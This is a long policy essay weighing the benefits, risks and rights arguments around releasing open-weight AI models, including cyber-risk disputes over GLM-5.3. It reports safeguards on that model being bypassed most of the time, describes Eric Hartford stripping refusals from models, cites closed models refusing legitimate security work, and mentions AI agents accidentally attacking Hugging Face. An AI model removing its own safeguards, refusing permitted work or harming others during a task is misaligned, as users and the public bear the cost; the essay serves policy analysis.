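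Companies that run a model themselves may lose the saving to the cost of processors, maintenance and staff. In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. Only 51 percent of those who used open models ran them in a finished service, compared with 63 percent of those who used closed models. When Mozilla asked about difficulties with open models, 27 percent of developers named the cost of infrastructure or computing, 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance, and 24 percent named maintenance. Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough.

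SlashData argues that companies cannot solve these difficulties just by spending more. The production rate for closed models rises from 54 percent at small businesses to 73 percent at large enterprises, while the rate for open models rises only from 53 to 57 percent. Another possible explanation is that large companies particularly value the security certifications and privacy terms that, as Mozilla acknowledges, closed providers include as standard. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

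Gradient Flow's *Open Models Will Absorb Most of the AI Spend* warns that when AI gets cheaper, companies may use so much more of it that they spend more in total. They still benefit if the extra work is worth the money.

### Adaptation to local needs

A general model may handle a language with few speakers or a particular hospital's abbreviations poorly. If the developer publishes its weights, someone with suitable examples can fine-tune it, run it wherever people need it and keep using that version for as long as they like. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to fit on their phone, without needing a signal.

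Krikorian's other examples provide less evidence of the value of published weights. A Swiss consortium trained its own national model on public supercomputers. A New Zealand broadcaster is building speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Both projects show that local organisations can build what large companies neglect, but the broadcaster's project depends on withholding some of its data. Krikorian offers all three examples as illustrations and doesn't measure how well the models work or what people would have used instead.

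Many people who want to adapt an open model lack the examples, processors or skills they need. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raised this objection soon after the US government began examining open models in October 2023, and said it was unclear how far such shortages limited the benefits. In Mozilla's survey, 18 percent of developers named fine-tuning or customisation as a difficulty. Fine-tuning also has limits. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a medical model that has to follow a patient's history over many years. If this requires a different architecture, the developers have to train a new model.

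Running a model locally usually means using a weaker one. On the index Mozilla used, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. The difference matters little for easy tasks. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes Dhruv Amin, co-founder of an app-building company, who compares using the most advanced models for everything to "chartering a jet to cross the street". The head of another software company told Gillin that open models were nearly as accurate as closed ones on business tasks, though he was citing a benchmark his own company had created.

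OpenAI will fine-tune some of its closed models too, but customers have to send it their data and follow its rules about what the data may contain. An open model therefore has a clear advantage for a hospital that cannot let records leave the building. A shop that only wants product descriptions in its house style could use either kind. The overall value of adaptation is still unknown. Nagle and Yue excluded fine-tuned models from their estimates. They thought the benefits of fine-tuning and shared knowledge had not yet been quantified but might be larger than any they had measured.

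### Competition

A start-up that builds on published weights does not have to pay to train a model, and it can threaten to switch hosting providers. Open models could also help people who never use them, because developers of closed models would have to improve their products or charge less to compete. This would only happen if an open model were close enough to the best closed ones that customers would consider switching to it.

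The research group Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla calculated it from tests of the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further results for particular skills.

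| Measure | Date | How far open models lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task completed | September 2026 | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Furniture assembly, judged from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
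| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

Mozilla also cites Epoch AI's four-month estimate, so the two reports are not entirely independent. It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. According to Mozilla, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the lag in general ability widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

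Public benchmarks may also understate the gap between open and closed models. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* suggests that many of the most impressive improvements in closed models do not show up on them. Mozilla found large differences on some demanding tests. When models had to retrieve several facts from a text of a million tokens, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 percent. On professional tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 led the open model Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63 percent of direct comparisons. A law firm might pay well for that difference, but a company that sorts customer emails might not notice it.

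Even when a good alternative exists, customers have to be willing to switch. In July 2025, open models on OpenRouter were used roughly 63 to 88 percent less than closed models with similar prices and scores. Nagle and Yue suggest several reasons, including the work of adapting software to another model, trust in familiar brands, and a mistaken belief that using an open model exposes a company's data to competitors. Since then, many customers have switched. Gillin reports that open models' share of traffic through Vercel, another service that connects developers to models, rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026. That month, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open, and seven of those eight came from China.

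Other terms of a release can limit competition. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission, which excluded the rivals best able to challenge Meta. Competition also depends on developers continuing to release good models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness to developers are worth less than half its cost to them, so they need longer-term reasons to keep releasing models openly. CSET warns that free models could also reduce the revenue that pays for research. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that if developers of open models rely heavily on distillation, closed developers in effect pay part of the cost. In that case, open models could undercut the companies whose work they depend on.

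By August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues had judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. It is therefore plausible that open models put pressure on closed developers. This pressure is harder to measure, because prices also fall when chips improve or closed developers compete with one another. Nagle and Yue thought that open models probably held down the prices of closed ones but could not rule out other explanations.

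### Outside scrutiny

Anyone who has a model's weights can test it as often as they like without the developer's permission. They can also publish results that others can check on exactly the same model, whereas the provider of a hosted model might change it before anyone repeats the tests. Nobel and colleagues argue that companies testing their own closed models have fewer testers and often keep the findings to themselves. With open weights, outsiders can find faults that a company has missed or chosen not to disclose.

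People still benefit only if someone competent looks, finds the fault and can do something about it. The difference between weights and code matters again here, because weights alone may not reveal a fault's cause. Nobel and colleagues mention that some models overuse the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in their training data. Without the data, outsiders can show the overuse but can only guess why it happens, and the same would be true of a more serious bias. They can try to train the bias away, but they may have to wait for the developer to deal with its source, as they would with a closed model.

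A correction also has to reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Installing the update protects Firefox users from such attacks. Developers cannot force an update on downloaded models, however, so a published flaw may remain usable in old copies indefinitely.

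CSET thought that more people would find and repair faults in open models, but that more would also exploit those faults, and it called for research to weigh the benefit against the risk. A fair test would compare how many serious faults outsiders find in open and closed models, and how many of these the developers then correct. Until someone runs this test, the argument that outside scrutiny improves open models rests mainly on an analogy with ordinary software, and that analogy is weakest for repairs.

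### When a closed model does better

If a translation agency wants the best translations for its money and a closed model provides them, the benefit argument gives it no reason to choose an open one. Many buyers may now be in this position. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) compared the strongest models available at each price. An open model was the best buy at 41 percent of price points in June 2026 but at only 3 percent by the end of October. Village is a software company and used its own index, which considers only capability and price. A buyer who cared only about those two things could still have had good reason to choose an open model in June and a closed one in October.

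A supporter of openness can reply that closed models might have improved less, or cost more, without competition from open ones. If so, open releases benefit even buyers who choose closed models, and a developer or government deciding about a release should count that benefit. The reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence of what closed developers would have done without that competition, which Nagle and Yue's data could not provide. If closed development gave society better results overall, after accounting for cost, adaptation, competition and scrutiny, the benefit argument would favour keeping models closed. Anyone who still wanted them open would need a different reason, such as users' right to control their own computing.

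## When weighing benefits counts against release

Anyone who justifies a release by its results has to count the harm as well as the good. OpenAI's founders first promised openness, but within a month they were using this reasoning to argue that they should become less open over time.

### A rule for the comparison

A developer who decides against publishing a model's weights can still host the model and let people use it that way. The fair comparison is therefore between release and the next best way of giving access. On this view a developer should publish the weights if

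added benefit > added probability of harm × size of the harm

where "added" means beyond what the next best form of access would bring. The right-hand side is the added expected harm. An extra 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion, for example, counts as a loss of $1 billion.

The numbers in this table are invented. The harm is a disaster costing $100 billion, and the benefits and chances are relative to not offering the model at all.

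| | Weak model, hosted | Weak model, weights released | Strong model, hosted | Strong model, weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Added chance of disaster | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Expected harm | $0 | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Benefit minus expected harm | $0.3 billion | $0.4 billion | $3.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

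Releasing the weak model instead of hosting it adds $0.2 billion in benefit and $0.1 billion in expected harm, so the developer should release it. Releasing the strong model instead of hosting it adds $1 billion in benefit and $2 billion in expected harm, so the developer should host it. Compared with keeping the strong model secret, releasing it would still do more good than harm, so someone who considered only those two options would publish the weights and overlook hosting, which is better.

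The decision about the strong model would change if release raised the chance of disaster by less than one percentage point instead of two. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, so people who accept the same rule can easily disagree about a particular model. The rule also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. If a model's users get the benefits but a disaster would harm people who never used it, a developer might reasonably want the benefits to exceed the expected harm by a wide margin.

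Stallman's argument treats users' freedom as a constraint that a decision must meet whatever the totals are. It therefore rules out hosting a model while withholding its weights, which is the best option for the strong model. The developer may then either release the strong model, for a net benefit of $2.5 billion, or not offer it, for no benefit. If the developer chooses by results, it will release the model, even though under the rule it should have stayed closed. But if release added a 6 percent chance of disaster, the expected harm of $6 billion would exceed the benefit, and the developer would have to keep the model private, so the public would lose the hosted service as well.

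One could instead put a value on users' control and add it to the benefits. In the example, a value above $1 billion would justify releasing the strong model. Freedom would then no longer be a constraint, because a large enough risk could outweigh it.

### What OpenAI meant by "open"

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), gave the company's goal as advancing AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. It said that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible, that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. It also warned that human-level AI could do immense damage if people built or used it incorrectly. The announcement thus presented openness as a way to benefit humanity, while already describing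 a danger that might make openness a bad way to do so.

Later that month the blogger Scott Alexander asked, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), whether OpenAI's plan would put dangerous technology into careless hands. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, discussed the essay in a January 2016 email to Elon Musk and other founders. He reasoned that if AI at some point improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued the company.

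Sutskever's distinction holds, since a patient can benefit from a drug that AI helped to discover without ever seeing the model. But people who have only been promised a share of the benefits depend on the developer to keep its promise, and the email proposed no way of holding OpenAI to it. If they had the model's weights, they would keep them whatever the developer later decided. Sutskever also thought that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, but the reason he gave was recruitment. Recruitment benefits OpenAI, so it counts in the rule only as far as it also helps society.

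In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separately considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected the short-term effects to be mostly good. His main worry was a race between developers when AI becomes very powerful. A developer with a one-year lead could spend six months making its system safer and still come first. If sharing its code and science had reduced its lead to a month, it would lose the race by spending those six months on safety, so it might skip that work.

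This danger comes from haste among developers, so it exists even if criminals never get hold of a model. It does not justify keeping everything secret. Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good in the long run too, and recognised that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI. Someone who fears a monopoly more than a race could accept his analysis and still favour publishing the science.

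### Pursuing the goals of openness by other means

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) based proposals for developers and governments on this kind of reasoning. They accepted that open source had so far brought large net benefits for most software and most AI, and thought that the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some future models to be too dangerous to release, at least at first, because those models could help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

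They argued that openness helps defenders more than attackers with ordinary software, but gave several reasons to expect the opposite with highly capable models. Attackers can disable the safeguards and may be able to add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning. They also learn more about a model's weaknesses than they could easily discover from outside. Defenders need a lot of time and money to find flaws, the repairs are often difficult, and nobody can make sure that users install them.

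Seger and colleagues then examined three goals that people hope to achieve through open release: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. They looked for less risky ways to reach each one. A developer could give researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers have, organise secure collaborations with outside institutions, or release a model in stages, widening access as evidence of its safety accumulates. To spread control, they suggested involving the public in decisions about how companies develop and govern AI.

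These proposals raise the standard that a release has to meet. If auditors can examine a closed model thoroughly, release is no longer the only way to get outside scrutiny. However, release should be compared with the access that a developer will actually provide. Auditors who depend on a developer's permission may lose it after an unwelcome finding, and a company that invites the public to comment on its decisions can still ignore the comments. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that the alternatives to release had shortcomings. They also doubted that developers would adopt these alternatives voluntarily, and wanted governments to be ready to enforce them through liability, licensing or fines.

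These alternatives serve the goal of wider control least well. According to an October 2026 Newsroom America article, Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, regards preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, though many experts still advocate staged release. Other researchers are trying to make release itself safer by training models without harmful material or making their safeguards resistant to tampering, but a recent paper found that no current approach withstands every attack.

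### The marginal-risk reply

A warning that an open model could help a criminal write a fraudulent email proves little if the criminal could already write one, or could get the same help from a closed model. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this objection in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed that anyone who claims that open models are dangerous should work through six steps:

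1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Provide evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found too little evidence to determine the marginal risk in most cases. Some studies of biological weapons, for example, had shown that a language model could supply worrying information but had not checked how much of it was already on the internet. The framework could also weigh against openness, as it did with fake sexual images of real people. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models already added considerably to this problem and that defences against such images were hard to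 find.

Their reply corrects the right-hand side of the rule, because only added harm should count against release. But it does not show that the added harm is small. A lack of evidence in 2024 about much weaker models is compatible with low or high risk, and it has little bearing on the models of 2026.

Marginal risk also depends on what other developers do. Suppose a rival has already released a model like the strong one in the table. Releasing another might then raise the chance of disaster by only 0.2 percentage points, adding $0.2 billion in expected harm. The added benefit would also shrink, perhaps to $0.3 billion, because people can already download the rival's model. Under the rule, release would now be justified by a margin of $0.1 billion.

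This reasoning is correct for a developer who cannot influence the rival, but it can lead everyone to a bad result. If two developers each expect the other to release, both will. The first release leaves society $1 billion worse off than hosting would have, and the second recovers only $0.1 billion of that. Keeping both models closed would have been better, but neither developer could achieve this alone. A developer who expects others to release anyway therefore has reason to seek an agreement with them, if one is possible, before releasing.

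By early 2026 the evidence of danger was stronger, though still incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It says open-weight models have significant benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources, but their misuse is harder to prevent and trace because nobody can recall weights once they are public and users can remove the safeguards. On cyberattacks, the report leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

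The gap between open and closed models helps to show how much a developer gains by withholding weights. In cyberattack tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If these gaps persist, keeping one model closed delays the spread of its abilities by several months but does not prevent it, and how useful the delay is depends on what defenders do in that time.

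### Testing instead of a ban

In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models, and reports circulated that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed Nvidia's letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models.

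Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. Whether the weights are public makes no difference to this risk. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models' own aims will be seriously flawed. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in these respects. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

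Amodei proposes instead to keep advanced chips out of China, to stop industrial-scale distillation, and to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the tests to determine whether an open model is too risky, so that nobody has to decide this in advance.

The rule supports testing a model before release, because a release is irreversible. In the invented example, suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that releasing the strong model would raise the chance of disaster by 0.5 or by 3.5 percentage points. The average is two points, so without a test the developer should host the model. If a test could reveal the true figure, the developer could release the model if the figure was 0.5, gaining $0.5 billion over hosting, and host it if the figure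 was 3.5. The test would be worth $0.25 billion on average. Real tests are less conclusive, and for an open model they would have to cover how other people might modify it, as Seger and colleagues recommended.

Under that requirement, two models with identical abilities might get different results on the same test. The developer of a closed model can cite the filters on its servers and its ability to close a customer's account, but an open model has to be safe without those safeguards. Mandatory testing could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable open models. The difference in treatment is justified to the extent that the risks differ, but it would also protect companies that sell hosted access.

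Anthropic is one of those companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been accused of wanting to shield its business from competition, which Amodei rejects. He points out that a ban would have protected American AI companies and that he opposed one. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that refused to sign the letter, and it was heading for a stock market listing that might value it at a trillion dollars. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to rely on measurements by others where they exist, but it does not refute Anthropic's arguments, and the companies that signed the letter have interests too.

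Critics also object to the testing itself. Fortune (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Sacks predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the United States would fall behind because China would not adopt the same rules. Delay is a drawback and should be counted. The point about China is harder to answer, since tests in one country do little if people everywhere can download an untested model from another. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it as well.

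Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, instead concludes from China's lead in open models that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because people will otherwise build on Chinese ones. Safer American models would help with users who want a good free model, but an attacker would still choose whichever model was most useful for the attack.

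### The dispute over GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai postponed the release of the weights by two weeks for safety tests. Selected partners got access first. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights before. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so people who run the model themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring.

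In April, Anthropic had announced a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without human help, but offered it only to trusted defenders. In a report for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. They argue that GLM-5.3 is such a model. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious people can do, though they concede that it can help defenders too.

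The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, which supports Anthropic's finding about its abilities. The percentages for its safeguards matter less than they may seem to, because people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however robust they are, as CAISI noted in an assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2. Better safeguards would have deterred casual misuse, but Anthropic's objection would apply to any open model with the same abilities.

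Neither finding measures marginal risk. That would require knowing how many successful attacks were carried out with GLM-5.3 that would have been impossible with older open models, closed models or the attackers' own skill. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, found the early evidence reassuring. He argued in early autumn that there was little public sign of change more than a month after the release, and that the world would have been more or less fine even if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more incidents as existing trends accelerated, but no sudden jump in risk.

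A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier view but admits to being nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" describes an expensive and turbulent period in which companies have to change how they maintain software. He also stresses that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For instance, an attacker exploiting the Firefox flaw that Epoch AI found with GLM-5.3 would still have to get people to visit a prepared website.

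The October disclosures are weak evidence for either side. Defenders often find the vulnerabilities that are disclosed and can then repair them, and closed models find vulnerabilities too. Lambert's prediction of an acceleration offers limited reassurance, because if release brings attacks forward by several months, defenders have that much less time to repair the software. Two weeks of testing with partners gave them much less time than the roughly four months between the announcement of Mythos and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

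### Defenders need capable models too

Supporters of release answer that defenders also lose when developers restrict capable models. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents accidentally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff asked closed models to help analyse the attack, but the questions set off the models' security filters, so the staff used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in an AI newsletter, reports that the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused when its author's team wanted to check its own software for security flaws.

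Such cases show that hosted access can fail the people it is supposed to protect, which lowers its value as the alternative in the rule, but they do not show that release is the only remedy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register to use the models that are best at finding exploits. If registration were quick and open to small companies, it would provide much of the same benefit without equipping attackers. But a company under attack will be better off with weights it has already downloaded if registration takes weeks or favours large customers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. It also mentions authorised security testing and work with sensitive data as legitimate uses of open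 models.

Whether access helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the danger. The industry letter says that broad access helps defenders, and Amodei replies that the opposite is at least as likely. For example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case. Software companies, by contrast, can repair a flaw within days or weeks of learning about it. The same model might therefore be worth releasing for its effect on computer security but too dangerous to release because of its knowledge of viruses. A developer that publishes the weights releases both abilities, unless it has trained the model without the dangerous knowledge.

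## The libertarian argument: the right to publish and run models

The libertarian case against forcibly stopping people from publishing or running a model combines three claims. Publishing a model may be a form of speech, running one may be part of the right to use one's own computer, and governments and large firms may find it harder to dominate everyone else if many people have capable models. The first two are claims about rights, which are supposed to hold whatever the consequences, while the third is a prediction that could turn out to be false.

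### Source code as speech

The best-known American precedent for treating software as speech concerns encryption. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in source code, and in instructions that restated the code in English. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish these, officials classed Snuffle as a munition and said he did. Bernstein sued. By the end of the case, the export rules at issue covered source code on the internet or a floppy disk but not the same code printed in a book.

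A trial court sided with Bernstein, and in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) two of three appeal judges agreed. They reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until another program translates it. Cryptographers use code to state their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that code can also control a machine. The judges replied that a practical function does not remove code's protection as speech, because otherwise the government could censor spoken words once computers could follow spoken commands.

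Under the licensing rules, officials could refuse a licence whenever publication seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Once they had referred an application to the president, they faced no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. The judges concluded that the rules restrained speech unconstitutionally.

The judges called their holding narrow. They wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer executes. They added that the government may block a publication in the rare case where it would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. The government had not argued that Snuffle would cause such damage.

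Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to express ideas, but he saw it mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine. He argued that most people who obtain such code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing how it works.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the majority's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The opinion is therefore not binding, although advocates still cite the case. Nelson had relied on an Ohio trial court's view that encryption code is mostly functional. A different appeals court reversed that trial court's decision in 2000 and held that source code is protected speech, so the protection of source code does not depend on *Bernstein* alone.

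### Are weights speech too?

Advocates of open models want to extend this protection from code to weights. Chilson and Whitehair (2024) argue for this in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, written on behalf of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology. They quote the trial court's 1996 ruling in Bernstein's case, which compared object code to a player piano roll. The roll holds music even though it directs an instrument and no musician reads it. They argue that weights likewise communicate information to a computer. Their argument rests on the trial judge's comparison, since the appeal judges left the status of object code open.

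In Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), Zuzanna Warso makes a European version of the argument. She argues that models encode knowledge from their training data and so communicate ideas, which means the European Convention on Human Rights covers them. She likens an open model to a book on how to set up a biology laboratory. A government may still restrict expression if the restriction is proportionate to its goal, but she thinks speculation about future dangers is not enough to meet this standard.

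The comparison with a book is weak in the most important respect, because a reader has to understand the book and do the work, while a model can do much of the work for somebody who understands very little. The appeal judges protected source code mainly because people read it, and nobody can read weights in that way. Bernstein's code could not encrypt a message because he had left out a component it needed, whereas a downloaded model works as soon as the user has the inference code and a suitable computer. Most people who download models fit Nelson's description of people who want a tool and not a discussion.

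On the whole, the speech argument is strong for papers and training code but much weaker for weights, which are what most disputes about release concern. A defender could answer that a recorded song is expression even though nobody can read the grooves of a record either. But a recording reproduces what a performer expressed, whereas a model produces answers that nobody composed. A court might still protect weights that researchers publish to support the claims in a paper.

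Even if courts treated weights as speech, some regulation could survive. The judges in Bernstein's case objected to vague criteria, unlimited delay and the lack of judicial review. A law that required safety tests before release could meet these objections by setting clear thresholds and a deadline, and letting developers appeal to a court. Chilson and Whitehair would object more strongly to a law that made developers train models to give answers the government preferred, because it would regulate content. The moral claim is much broader than the constitutional one, since a libertarian who believes that nobody may forcibly prevent publication would reject both laws, however fair the procedure.

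Ordinary statutes may protect publishers more reliably. Stout (2026) explains in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the law American presidents use for economic sanctions exempts informational materials, and that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Export blacklists restrict what Americans may supply to a named company, but they do not stop Americans from downloading a file the company has made public. However, Congress could change these statutes, so any right that depends on them also depends on continued majority support.

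### Running what one likes on one's own machine

In 2023 Eric Hartford published versions of several open models from which he had removed the built-in refusals. Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, gave four reasons:

1. The refusals reflected American popular culture and one company's politics, while other groups deserve models that suit them.
2. They interfered with legitimate work, such as a novel with murderous characters.
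3. A computer should do what its owner wants, as a toaster or a car does.
4. People who want to add their own values to a model need one without somebody else's to start from.

Only the appeal to ownership is a libertarian argument. The other arguments concern the benefits of choice, and someone could answer them by offering a wider range of models with different safeguards. That would not answer the appeal to ownership, because Hartford would still object to a model on his own computer arguing with him. He accepts that refusals are good for public services such as ChatGPT, which is consistent with his appeal to ownership because the company owns those servers and may decide what they do.

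Hartford's own example of a car shows that ownership has limits. A car's owner still needs a licence to drive it on a public road, because driving endangers others. Hartford ends by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they would be with a knife or a lighter. On this view, a person who asks out of curiosity how to build a bomb has wronged nobody, and the law should act only if they start to build one.

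Montana turned a version of this idea into law when its governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on 16 April 2025. Its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had won passage of a law protecting Bitcoin mining two years earlier. The act derives a right to own and use "computational resources" from the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression. It defines these resources to include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it appears to cover a downloaded model. State and local governments may restrict lawful use of these resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* identifies this as strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply.

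If a Montana city banned residents from running any model without built-in refusals, the act would require it to show that the ban served a compelling interest, meaning one of the highest order, and that nothing less restrictive would do. The city would probably lose, because it could punish fraud or threats directly. A narrower rule might survive if it protected the public from deception, or individuals from people who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, because the act counts both aims as compelling interests.

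The protection has large gaps. It covers only lawful purposes, which invites disputes about whether a legislature can avoid the test by outlawing a purpose. The act doesn't change federal law or intellectual property rights, and it doesn't restrict private companies. Its sponsors also left room for some regulation of AI. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill under an earlier title about shutting down critical infrastructure controlled by AI. In the final text, operators of such infrastructure only have to write a risk management policy.

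Other states have had less success. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* reported similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and one in Idaho that failed in committee. NH Liberty's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026) shows that New Hampshire's bill added privacy to the grounds for the right. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* urged legislators to make New Hampshire the second state, after Montana, to pass such a law. But according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026), the bill went to further study and did not become law.

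Gizmodo also pointed out that these bills appeared while large corporations were racing to build data centres. Montana's definition covers both a laptop and a warehouse full of processors, so a law defended as protecting individual owners may benefit companies that want to build data centres more. Libertarians need not object to this in principle, because they think companies' owners have property rights too, but it matters to anyone who supports such laws in order to limit corporate power.

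### Many owners as a check on power

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks warns of "digital feudalism". He argues that if developers keep their best models closed, workers, small businesses and public agencies will depend on a few companies for essential tools that they must rent and cannot inspect or change. Brooks noted that OpenAI had just released an open model weaker than its closed GPT-5, and that Meta was suggesting it might keep its most capable future models closed.

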